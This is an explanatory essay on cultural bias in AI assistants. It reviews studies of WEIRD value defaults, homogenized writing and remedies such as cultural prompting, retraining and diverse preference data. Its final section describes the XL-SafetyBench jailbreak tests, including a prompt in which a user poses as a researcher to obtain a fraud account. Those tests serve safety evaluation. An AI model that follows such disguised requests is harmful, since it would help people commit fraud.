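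The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT repeatedly ranked richer, well-documented regions favourably. When asked where people are smarter, it put all the high-income countries in the top group. It placed every African country except Tunisia and South Africa in the middle or below, and ranked Chad last. Within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it tended to rate people in whiter or richer neighbourhoods as more beautiful.

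The pattern has exceptions. Iran came first for poetry, and Nigeria scored highly for music. Kerche and colleagues explain the results by five overlapping biases:

- Availability: the model has more text about some places than others.
- Pattern: it repeats words that often occur together.
- Averaging: it blends many sources into one impression.
- Trope: it recycles stereotypes.
- Proxy: it relies on things that are easy to count. Venture capital may stand in for "entrepreneurial spirit", for example, which overlooks informal businesses.

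They call this reading interpretive. They did not test how closely the rankings follow income and couldn't inspect the model's training data, so the explanations are plausible guesses.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a slight preference look like a strong one. The scoring is zero-sum, so some country has to come last unless they all tie. Most users also won't see such a ranking. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in its ordinary interface for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria, although the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western.

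The rankings could do harm if a business used a similar model to choose between suppliers or job applicants from different countries, because the model would again be forced to choose. Kerche and colleagues raise this kind of risk for hiring and investment but did not test it.

### Writing with suggestions

The most direct experiment on any of these routes concerns writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza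 or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The Indians' and Americans' texts had an average embedding similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Some increase was inevitable, because the same model had written about half of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. Comparing texts when only one group had help is more informative. Suggestions brought the Indians' texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unaided ones, and the Americans' texts 0.12 closer to the Indians' unaided ones. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards American style. They may be right, but the Indians also accepted more suggestions, so their texts would probably have changed more even if the suggestions had been culturally neutral.

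The emails are the most striking part of the study because they contained no dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. A program trained to guess the country was right 82.9% of the time for unaided emails and 60% for assisted ones. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the assisted emails, so the suggestions removed nearly all the difference the program could use. But this result rests on 118 emails. The significance tests on similarity also treat every pair of texts as a separate observation, although each text appears in at least 24 pairs, so the similarity results look more certain than they are.

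The suggestions seem to have changed how people described their customs more than which customs they chose. Unaided essays on Diwali described religious worship, including worship of the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who had them.

It is less clear that the Indian writers lost anything. They finished 35% faster, and the researchers measured their texts but didn't measure whether the writers or their readers preferred them. Sounding American may help a request for leave sent to a boss in Chicago, but someone describing Diwali for a family history has more to lose from it.

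### Variety across a society

Help that benefits each writer can still make a society's writing and ideas more uniform. In experiments that Sourati and colleagues review, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. One explanation, reported in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), is that the model proposes similar ideas to different users. Sourati and colleagues also describe tests in which it was harder to predict an author's politics, personality, age or gender from posts and essays after a model had polished them.

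These studies support the claim that assistants reduce variety in the short run. The larger claim, that societies will become worse at solving problems, relies on older research in which groups whose members reasoned differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. In their opinion article, Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies of how people's reasoning changes are still missing.

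USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a related opinion piece by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, including Sourati. They call the assistants' perspective "WHELM", for Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. They warn of a feedback loop in which people publish text written with AI and developers train the next models on it. The loop is plausible, but how much it narrows a culture would depend on how much of that text developers keep in the training data and what else they include.

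Uniformity can also be useful. Sourati and colleagues accept that variety makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand one another, and that a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects. For example, the change that Agarwal and colleagues call a loss of cultural nuance could protect a job applicant from a village in Java if it keeps the recruiter from knowing where she comes from.

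*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether sameness is a problem depends on the task. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same answer, but people who ask how to raise a child should not all get the same advice. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats sameness as the failure when the goal is fair representation, because it erases differences among people. Even then, a developer has to decide which differences count, and people disagree about that, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points out.

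### Errors that coincide

Asking several advisers helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose *n* assistants each estimate how far a person should put his own wishes ahead of his family's. Each estimate has the same bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two assistants have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

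Suppose, for illustration, that the shared bias b is 2, the standard deviation σ of each assistant's random error is 1, and the random errors are uncorrelated. One assistant then has an expected squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, and the average of four has 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Averaging removes most of the random error but none of the shared bias. If the random errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected squared error for four assistants is 4.85, only slightly below the 5 for one.

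The man in Indonesia could therefore ask Claude and Gemini as well, get similar advice, and mistake it for three independent opinions. He would be more confident, but the advice would be no better. The mathematics is certain, but its relevance depends on how much the assistants' biases overlap. Since the assistants agree more on tolerance than on religion and authority, a second one may be more useful for questions about religion and authority than for questions about tolerance.

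### Epistemic injustice

Some critics think an assistant can wrong people even if nothing bad happens to them afterwards. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging people as knowers. One form is disbelieving someone because of who they are. Another is leaving people without shared concepts for making sense of their own experience.

Suppose a student in Ghana asks an assistant what gives life to the body. The assistant explains cells, oxygen and the brain, then mentions what Plato and Descartes thought about the soul. In the thought of the Akan, the largest group of peoples in Ghana, a person is alive because of the *okra*, which comes from the supreme being and leaves the body at death. The assistant's biology is correct, but if every answer she gets is like this one, she may conclude that her own tradition has no answer to the question. *On Epistemic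 Diversity in Large Language Models* argues more generally that a correct answer can still narrow access to knowledge if a system repeatedly offers one framing where several are valid.

One omission doesn't prove an injustice. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things a critic must specify before calling an omission erasure. The framework applies to the invented case as follows.

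| Component | In the Akan case |
|---|---|
| Target: what the answer may erase | The *okra* as an account of life |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The assistant's answer |
| Background conditions: past patterns not to repeat | Colonial and missionary schooling that treated Akan ideas as superstition |
| Base knowledge: what the answer should draw on | Written and spoken Akan philosophy, as well as biology |
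| Alternative: an answer that repeats the pattern less | One that includes the *okra* among accounts of the soul |
| De-emphasis: how the two answers differ | The first gives the *okra* no space, and the second gives it some |

The main dispute will probably be over the base knowledge. If the student is revising for a biology exam, the answer needs only physiology, and leaving out the *okra* doesn't wrong her. The omission is harder to defend if the answer brings in Descartes. A developer might reply that the training text contained little about Akan thought. Liu and colleagues don't accept this as a complete excuse, because users of a general-purpose system may reasonably expect it to draw on knowledge written in other languages.

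The obvious objection is that no answer can mention every tradition, and that including the Akan but not the Ewe repeats the problem on a smaller scale. There is no single Akan view either. The Ghanaian philosophers Kwame Gyekye and Kwasi Wiredu disagreed about whether the *okra* is an immaterial soul. An assistant could partly address this by saying which accounts it has chosen and offering others. To show that assistants have this fault, a critic would have to ask several of them the same question repeatedly and count the omissions. The count would not settle whether the omissions wrong anyone, which is a moral question.

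### Whether WEIRD values protect human rights

Some of the values that make an assistant look WEIRD are also human rights, so moving it away from WEIRD answers could make it worse. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages.

The models answered questions from the seventh round of the World Values Survey. For each model, the researchers ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. They used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with five others, one each for how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic the countries were. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

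GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then compared each answer with the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional documents: the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration for Southeast Asia, the Arab Charter and the African Charter. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the models labelled it as conflicting with an article. Two of the researchers also labelled 150 answers by hand. The two agreed on 88% of these answers, and the models' labels matched the final labels on 91%.

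In the table, "closeness" is the average of each model's five tau values, and the other columns give the percentage of answers that conflicted with each document.

| Model | Closeness to WEIRD | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
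| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Those figures match the percentage-point gaps between these models and GPT-4 on the Universal Declaration. Qwen did only 0.1 points worse than GPT-3.5, which is just as WEIRD as GPT-4. Llama-3 is much more WEIRD than Qwen but did worse on all four documents.

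Across the five models, closeness to WEIRD values correlates at −.57 with violations of the Universal Declaration, meaning that the more WEIRD models tended to have fewer violations, as Zhou and colleagues describe. The correlation is +.55 for the ASEAN declaration, where the more WEIRD models tended to do worse, and −.07 and −.23 for the Arab and African charters. Five models are far too few to trust any of these correlations, but they don't show a consistent trade-off. GPT-4 did best on all four documents, and since GPT-3.5 did not, the reason is probably something other than WEIRD values, such as more thorough safety training.

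The "violations" also include some odd cases. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a conflict with political rights, although saying that something happens doesn't mean approving of it. In clearer cases, BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model of the five, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. The paper's survey topics total 279 items, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM on the Universal Declaration may come to about ten answers.

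The argument in principle is stronger than the statistics. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. An assistant that copied typical Tajik answers would tell most women there that beatings are sometimes acceptable, which few critics of WEIRD defaults want.

That doesn't justify protecting the rest of the WEIRD default. Someone can reject wife-beating and still believe that brothers should settle a quarrel through their parents. Human rights also aren't purely Western. African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and the regional documents also affirm dignity and equality. The African Charter adds duties, including a duty to respect one's parents at all times, whereas ChatGPT gave the Indonesian different advice.

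### Five possible targets

A developer who replaces a default needs a target for the new one. Pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing AI systems to serve people with different values, includes several targets. "Overton" pluralism presents the range of reasonable views in one answer, "steerable" pluralism adjusts the answer to the user, and "distributional" pluralism matches the spread of views in a population. A developer can combine any of these with a minimum set of basic rights, and a society can also rely on many different assistants. The table applies each target to the Indonesian family dispute.

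| Target | What the man would get | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasonable views | Setting limits, asking an elder to mediate, or holding a family meeting, with the costs of each | He sees the options that ChatGPT left out, and nobody assigns him a culture | A clear recommendation |
| Adjustment to the user | Advice that follows from who is involved and what he wants | The best fit, if the assistant has understood him | Privacy, and perhaps a view that challenges his own |
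| A population's distribution | One of the answers Indonesians would give, as often as they would give it | Minority views survive across many users | Any connection between the answer and his situation |
| A rights floor | Any of the above, but never advice to accept violence or a forced marriage | Protection from the worst advice | Some freedom for communities to disagree about where the floor lies |
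| Many assistants | Different advice from different products | Errors coincide less often | Time, and perhaps quality |

Showing several views still requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, so it may be less safe than it seems. The views can also share a premise. If all three options treat the dispute as the man's own problem to solve, he has more choices, but the answer still assumes an individual with preferences. Long lists are also tiring for someone who is upset.

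Adjusting to the user works best if the assistant asks. Guessing from language is easier, and MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* reports that models already express a more or less independent outlook depending on the language of the prompt. But an Indonesian who has already tried three family meetings doesn't need an assistant to recommend harmony because he writes in Indonesian. Telling a model to speak as a member of a group can also produce a caricature. Sourati and colleagues quote a model that was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration and first wrote that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". According to UMass Amherst (2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues describe their paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, as "a cautionary tale".

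Matching a distribution has a cost that is easy to miss. Suppose 60% of Indonesians would want advice to hold a family meeting, 25% to ask an elder and 15% to set limits (invented figures). If the assistant picks its answer at random in those proportions, the chance that a user gets the advice they want is

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

If the assistant always recommended a family meeting, 60% of users would get what they want, but the other 40% never would. Matching the distribution serves fewer users overall, though it serves some in each group. Asking one good question could serve more users than either approach.

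Another problem with following the national majority is that people within a country disagree a great deal. An assistant that always repeated the majority's view could make life harder for Indonesians who already have to defend their choices to their families. The variety may also not be real. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites studies in which models with different personas became more alike during debate, and in which simulated societies tended towards unanimity where real people disagreed.

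A rights floor would settle the Indonesian case only if the dispute were serious enough. If his parents were forcing him to marry, the assistant should not tell him to give in, because the Universal Declaration requires the free and full consent of both spouses. But the floor would permit almost any answer to a quarrel about who pays for a grandmother's care. The danger is that a developer keeps adding to the floor until it contains the whole WEIRD default. Zhou and colleagues' annotators disagreed even on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anybody's rights, so the floor should probably contain only what several charters clearly share.

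More assistants on the market don't guarantee more outlooks, because separately built models, including Chinese ones, already share much of the same cultural lean. If assistants did differ, a market with many of them would preserve those differences without any single company having to choose them. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model suggests that each user may sensibly pick the most capable assistant, even if everyone would be better off with a wider range in use. Assistants built for smaller languages would therefore have to be good enough for people to choose them.

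For personal advice, an assistant could reasonably combine a narrow rights floor with a question about the user's situation, and offer two or three real options if the user doesn't want to answer. The Indonesian would then learn that he could ask an uncle to mediate, and could still decide to break with his relatives. Other tasks require different targets. For example, a researcher who uses a model to predict how Indonesians will answer a survey needs the population's distribution of answers, including those that fall below any rights floor.

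## Changing the defaults and checking the result

After choosing a new default, a developer can add a line to the prompt, retrain the model briefly on survey answers, collect new ratings, rewrite the assistant's principles, or build another model, listed here roughly from least to most expensive. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies by asking the model more survey questions, so it is often unclear whether they would change the advice users get.

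### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. Tao and colleagues tested it by adding a country to each of their ten descriptions of the respondent, so that the model answered the map's ten questions as, for example, an average human being born and living in Jordan. They repeated this for 107 countries and territories and measured how far the model's answers were from each one's real position on the map.

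| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that got closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column can mislead on its own because it doesn't show how much closer each model got. GPT-3 got closer to about as many countries as GPT-4-turbo did, but its average distance fell by only 0.28 units, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4-turbo. Even GPT-4o's remaining distance of 1.57 is large, about the same as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

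The averages also hide opposite results for different countries. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from that country from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. A model that starts 0.20 units from a country can hardly get closer, so some loss was likely, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o moved so far. Perhaps it exaggerated whatever it associates with Finns. The distance from Taiwan also grew, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the model had plenty of room to improve there.

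Cultural prompting takes one sentence, but somebody has to know which country to name. A company that serves only Indonesia can put the sentence in its system prompt. A global company has to ask users for their country, guess it, or leave the correction to users who notice that an answer doesn't fit their culture.

### Newer models that barely move

A prompt that worked on GPT-4o may not work on its successors. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested cultural prompting on four OpenAI and two DeepSeek models. They used psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores a population on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model completed the survey 20 times in English and 20 times in simplified Chinese under each of three conditions: with no country named, with the United States named, and with China named, for a total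 of 17,280 answers.

The study measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the absolute differences between their scores on the six dimensions. It classed a total of 90 or less as strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 as soft alignment.

When asked in English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3 gave answers at a distance of 68.5 from the United States, compared with 76.25 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 76.75 for GPT-5. Neither naming China nor asking in Chinese brought any of these three within 120 of China, and both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and prompt. Naming China in the English prompt did move the older GPT-4o closer, to a distance of 114.75 from China. GPT-4.1 came within 89.25 of China when the questions were in Chinese and no country was named.

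Averaging the published totals over the six models gives these distances from China:

| Language of the questions | No country named | China named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 225 | 158 |
| Simplified Chinese | 191 | 177 |

Naming China in English worked better than naming it in Chinese, though a developer might reasonably expect the country's name to work best in the local language.

The distances need careful interpretation because Luther and Brown added a constant to each dimension to centre the range of calculated scores on 50. If that range came only from the models, as it appears to, a model's distance from China depends partly on how close China's own scores are to 50. The constants don't affect how far a model's scores move between prompts. But the questions asked about "the average person", so if a model's scores didn't move, it may have predicted Chinese opinion poorly rather than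 held fixed American views.

GPT-4's default was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75) in this test, but its nearest country on the Inglehart–Welzel map was Australia. Relying on one questionnaire can therefore be misleading.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown extended the test to eight models and six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. GPT-5 was resistant, as in the earlier study. It again aligned strongly only with the United States, where the prompt made little difference (87.13 before, 82.83 after). DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted well in this test, although it had been resistant in the earlier one.

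### Which wording to use

In a prompt, you can say that the user is from Indonesia, tell the model to answer as an Indonesian, or ask it to predict how Indonesians would answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared these three approaches on World Values Survey questions. Asking for a prediction moved the answers towards the real national distribution most consistently, while the other two had weaker or less predictable effects.

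This is useful for simulating a survey, but a man in a family dispute doesn't want a forecast of Indonesian opinion. The first wording, which states only where the user lives, is closest to his situation. In Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a similar sentence made advice in English less individualist. This is some evidence that a prompt changes advice as well as survey answers, though nobody checked whether the new advice was better.

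Telling a model to play a person can make its answers less like people's. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), a persona brought Qwen and OLMo closer to people's answers but moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away. Personas from the United Kingdom and South Africa tended to make the match worse, and Brazilian ones made almost no difference. The models also matched people's judgements about what is acceptable more closely than their personal choices. For example, a model may correctly say that Indonesians value consensus but overestimate how many of them would give way to an aunt.

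A developer can have software search for a better prompt wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found uneven gains, and some countries remained difficult for some models. It tested only forced-choice survey questions, so it doesn't show whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

A prompt could also bring a model's average answer closer to a country's while making its answers too uniform. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines this trade-off. Its prompt gives the model a marital status, sex, region, age, education and social class, then tells it to convince readers that a person with those traits made its choice. According to the paper, this strips away the neutral tone typical of assistants. It might also encourage stereotypes, because the answer most likely to convince readers that it came from a widow in rural Java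 may not be the one most such widows would give.

### Retraining on survey answers

Someone with access to a model's parameters can change the model itself, and this can take very little computing. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* retrained two small models, Poland's Bielik-11B and China's Qwen3-4B, in under 15 minutes each on a single graphics processor.

The researchers first had the models answer as people from 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model rated how important God is in the person's life from 1 to 10, answering 100 times per group. The researchers compared the answers with those of real people in the same group, using the Wasserstein distance divided by 9, so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

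They then picked the five groups that each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They used each group's most common answers to other survey questions as training examples, leaving out everything about religion. The training method, LoRA, leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

The table gives the average change in distance afterwards. Negative numbers mean a better match.

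| Groups | Bielik, trained on five American groups | Qwen, trained on five Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −0.058 (from 0.342 to 0.284) | +0.082 (from 0.578 to 0.659) |
| Other American groups | +0.008 | −0.047 |
| Slovak groups | −0.032 | −0.001 |
| Other Chinese groups | +0.077 | +0.085 |

Bielik got closer to all five groups, by an average of 16.8%. The researchers conclude that Bielik learned how such Americans answer surveys in general and applied this to religion. The other rows make that doubtful. Of the 12 American groups not used in training, six matched better and six matched worse, while 20 of the 23 Slovak groups improved. A simpler explanation is that the training pushed Bielik's answers about God up for every group. This improved the match with religious populations but worsened it with the Chinese, more than half of whom answered 1.

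The training that produced this improvement also increased the distance for the Chinese groups, by 50.2% on average and by 251% for Chinese men over 65 with little education. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American before the training and all Chinese afterwards. Yet the average change across all 58 groups outside the training set was not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at that average would have called the method safe.

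Qwen's match got worse for four of its five target groups and barely changed for the fifth. The researchers suspect that its smaller size and earlier post-training caused this, but Qwen also had fewer examples and started further from its targets, so the cause is unclear.

The study doesn't show that retraining changes advice. It scored one survey question and collected no free text. Every prompt included a persona, so it didn't measure the default either. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models fine-tuned on survey data predict answers well for the kinds of questions they have seen and less well for new ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites some evidence of wider effects from CultureLLM, a project that trained a separate version of a model for each culture on examples expanded from survey questions. These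 versions got better at tasks such as detecting offensive language, but classifying a sentence is very different from advising someone about their parents.

The choice of training examples can also lead a model to present a group as unanimous. A model that perfectly learned each group's most common answer would give that answer every time, even though people in the group disagree. Training on the full range of answers, in the proportions people gave them, would avoid this.

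The same paper cites an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. Translating an American company's example answers into Indonesian for training may therefore do little to change the outlook behind them.

### Showing raters answers they might want

Developers can learn from surveys what people believe, but not which reply they would like from an assistant. Preference data can record which reply people prefer, but only if the one they want is among those shown.

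Suppose three Indonesians rate answers to a question about a family quarrel (an invented example). The first would like to ask a respected uncle to mediate, the second would give way this time to keep the peace, and the third would set limits. The developer could show them either of these sets:

| Four answers generated separately | Chosen by | Four answers generated together | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
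| Tell your relatives what you want | Nobody | Tell your relatives where your limits are | Third rater |
| Set clear limits | Third rater | Ask a respected uncle to mediate | First rater |
| Put your own well-being first and see them less | Nobody | Give way this time to keep the peace | Second rater |
| Explain calmly, then stick to your decision | First and second raters | Call a family meeting | Nobody |

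With the set on the left, the first two raters pick the mildest answer because nothing better is available. The results then suggest that most Indonesians prefer calm self-assertion. Training on these choices makes the assistant more likely to recommend something that two of the three raters didn't want, and no more likely to suggest an uncle. Adding raters would make the mistaken result look more certain.

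The set on the right records three different preferences, so the developer can see the disagreement but still has to decide how to handle it.

Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common. When one model writes four answers separately, often none of them is traditional or survival-oriented. Their remedy, negatively-correlated sampling, is to generate the answers together so that including one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one reply, so each can differ from those before it. On average across models, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither.

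It would take many separate answers to do as well. If every answer has the same probability *p* of being traditional, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which gives a *p* of about 4%. Reaching 60% would then take about 23 separate answers, and in practice probably more, because some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional answer. No rater would compare 23 answers carefully.

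In one example, a user writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" The four answers GPT-4o generated separately all open with "Of course!" and ask what the user has in mind. Of the four it generated together, one welcomes the break, one offers to talk through the task, one suggests five minutes of work first, and one says that life isn't all about productivity. Raters with strict and relaxed views of work would each find an answer to choose from this second set.

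### Whether models learn from the varied answers

To test whether the varied sets improve training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM, an existing collection of conversations about values. One set came from a single Llama model that answered separately each time, one from 21 models that also answered separately, and one from the same Llama model with the new instruction. GPT-4o then picked the answer in each set that best expressed the chosen values, such as traditional ones.

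They tried four ways of teaching a model these preferences:

- Prompt steering puts ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt and changes no parameters.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs, to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several new answers, scores them, and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

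GPT-4o compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A result of 50% means that it found no difference overall. These are the results for the larger Llama model, with traditional values as the target:

| Method | One model, separate answers | 21 models, separate answers | One model, answers generated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
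| DPO, after fine-tuning | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO, after fine-tuning | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Answers that one model generated together were more useful than answers from 21 models, which fits the evidence that separate models tend to answer alike. This held in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was using examples in the prompt to steer the smaller Llama model towards survival values, so the paper's claim of improvement across all methods and values is slightly too strong.

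The GRPO comparison is a little unfair. Some models trained on the separate answers collapsed, at worst replying "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers kept some of these models closer to their starting point than the ones trained on varied answers, which also limited how much the constrained models could learn. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern without this adjustment.

Unlike the survey retraining, this experiment changed free-text answers. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates as traditional. A traditional Indonesian or a traditional American might not like them. Each model learned one value at a time, and the researchers don't recommend deploying any of them.

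### A dataset built this way

Zhang and colleagues then used the method with people. Their Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers based on their own opinions. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

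Collecting such data is expensive. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The work took two rounds in 2025, and the organisers removed more than 350 people for poor work.

The raters are less varied than the list of countries suggests. The instructions and written explanations were all in English, so every rater needed some English. About 82% of the Indian raters had completed post-secondary education, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. The researchers built smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance them by education. If assistants already lean towards the values of educated people, a dataset like this could correct for nationality without correcting that lean.

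The model that writes the candidate answers also limits what raters can choose. If Llama's sets of four diverse answers never mention an uncle, the dataset won't either. Developers could ask people in Jakarta or Recife to write some of the candidates. They should also test an assistant trained on the dataset, since the experiments with the four methods used PRISM prompts and a model as the rater.

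### Asking the public to write the rules

A written principle can shape many of an assistant's answers at once, unlike a rating, which applies to a single answer. A company can let the public write some of its principles by collecting proposals, finding out which have broad support, adding those to the document that lists its principles, and training a model on that document.

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from the public, a method called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, this reduced bias across nine social dimensions on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1% of the unmodified model's, which suggests that training on public principles need not make a model less capable.

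The result is weak evidence about cultural defaults, because a model can avoid stereotypes and still assume that a family dispute is one person's problem to solve. Who takes part also matters. If all the participants come from one country, most may support a principle such as "respect the user's choices" without asking whether the choice belongs to the user or to the family. Members of an international panel could also agree on that principle but interpret it differently.

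To show what the public changed, a company would have to publish its rules from before and after the public's input, and train otherwise identical models on each version. Testers could then check whether advice changed on the topics the new rules cover and stayed the same on others.

### Models built for one country

Building a separate model is the most demanding remedy, and its results have been mixed. Luther and Brown say that attempts in Sweden and Japan to align models with the national culture had limited success. Bielik, the Polish model, also shows little sign of being closer to Poles than to other people. Before its retraining, the distance between its answers and those of Slovaks, who stood in for Poles because that survey round didn't include Poland, was 0.249, compared with 0.288 for Americans. It was closest to the Chinese, at 0.173, probably because so many of them gave the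 same answer that their distribution was easy to match. Qwen, a Chinese model, was further from Chinese people (0.436) than any other model in the study was from any country.

Local models might still be better at noticing local customs and dangers. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 local models and 10 leading international ones with 5,500 prompts for ten countries, including Indonesia, India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Each country has its own prompts in its own language.

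Most of the prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to trick a model into helping. In a Korean example, the user poses as a researcher and asks for a "historical" account of a fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Translating an English list of dangerous requests would not have produced this example.

The remaining 100 prompts per country test cultural awareness. Each is an ordinary request that mentions a local taboo in passing, such as a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye. The model passes if it notices the problem without being asked.

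A model can withstand a Korean jailbreak by refusing it or by failing to understand it. Suppose two models each face 100 attacks, and both have an attack success rate of 30%. The first refuses 65 of the remaining attacks and gives irrelevant replies to 5, while the second refuses 5 and gives irrelevant replies to 65. The second model may become more dangerous as its Korean improves, so Choi and colleagues report irrelevant and incoherent replies separately.

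Local models with fewer successful attacks tended to give more irrelevant replies (the correlation between the two rates was −0.81). Part of this correlation is expected, because every reply is either a success, a refusal or irrelevant, so more of one leaves less room for the others. But the correlation would be much weaker if refusals accounted for most of the differences in safety. The researchers reasonably conclude that several local models look safe because they don't engage with the request.

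The international models also have weaknesses. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 29.1% of the time with the American prompts, 33.8% with the Indonesian ones and 80.0% with the Emirati ones. The prompts differ between countries, so some sets may be harder to resist. Even so, a developer in Dubai shouldn't rely on a safety score from American tests.

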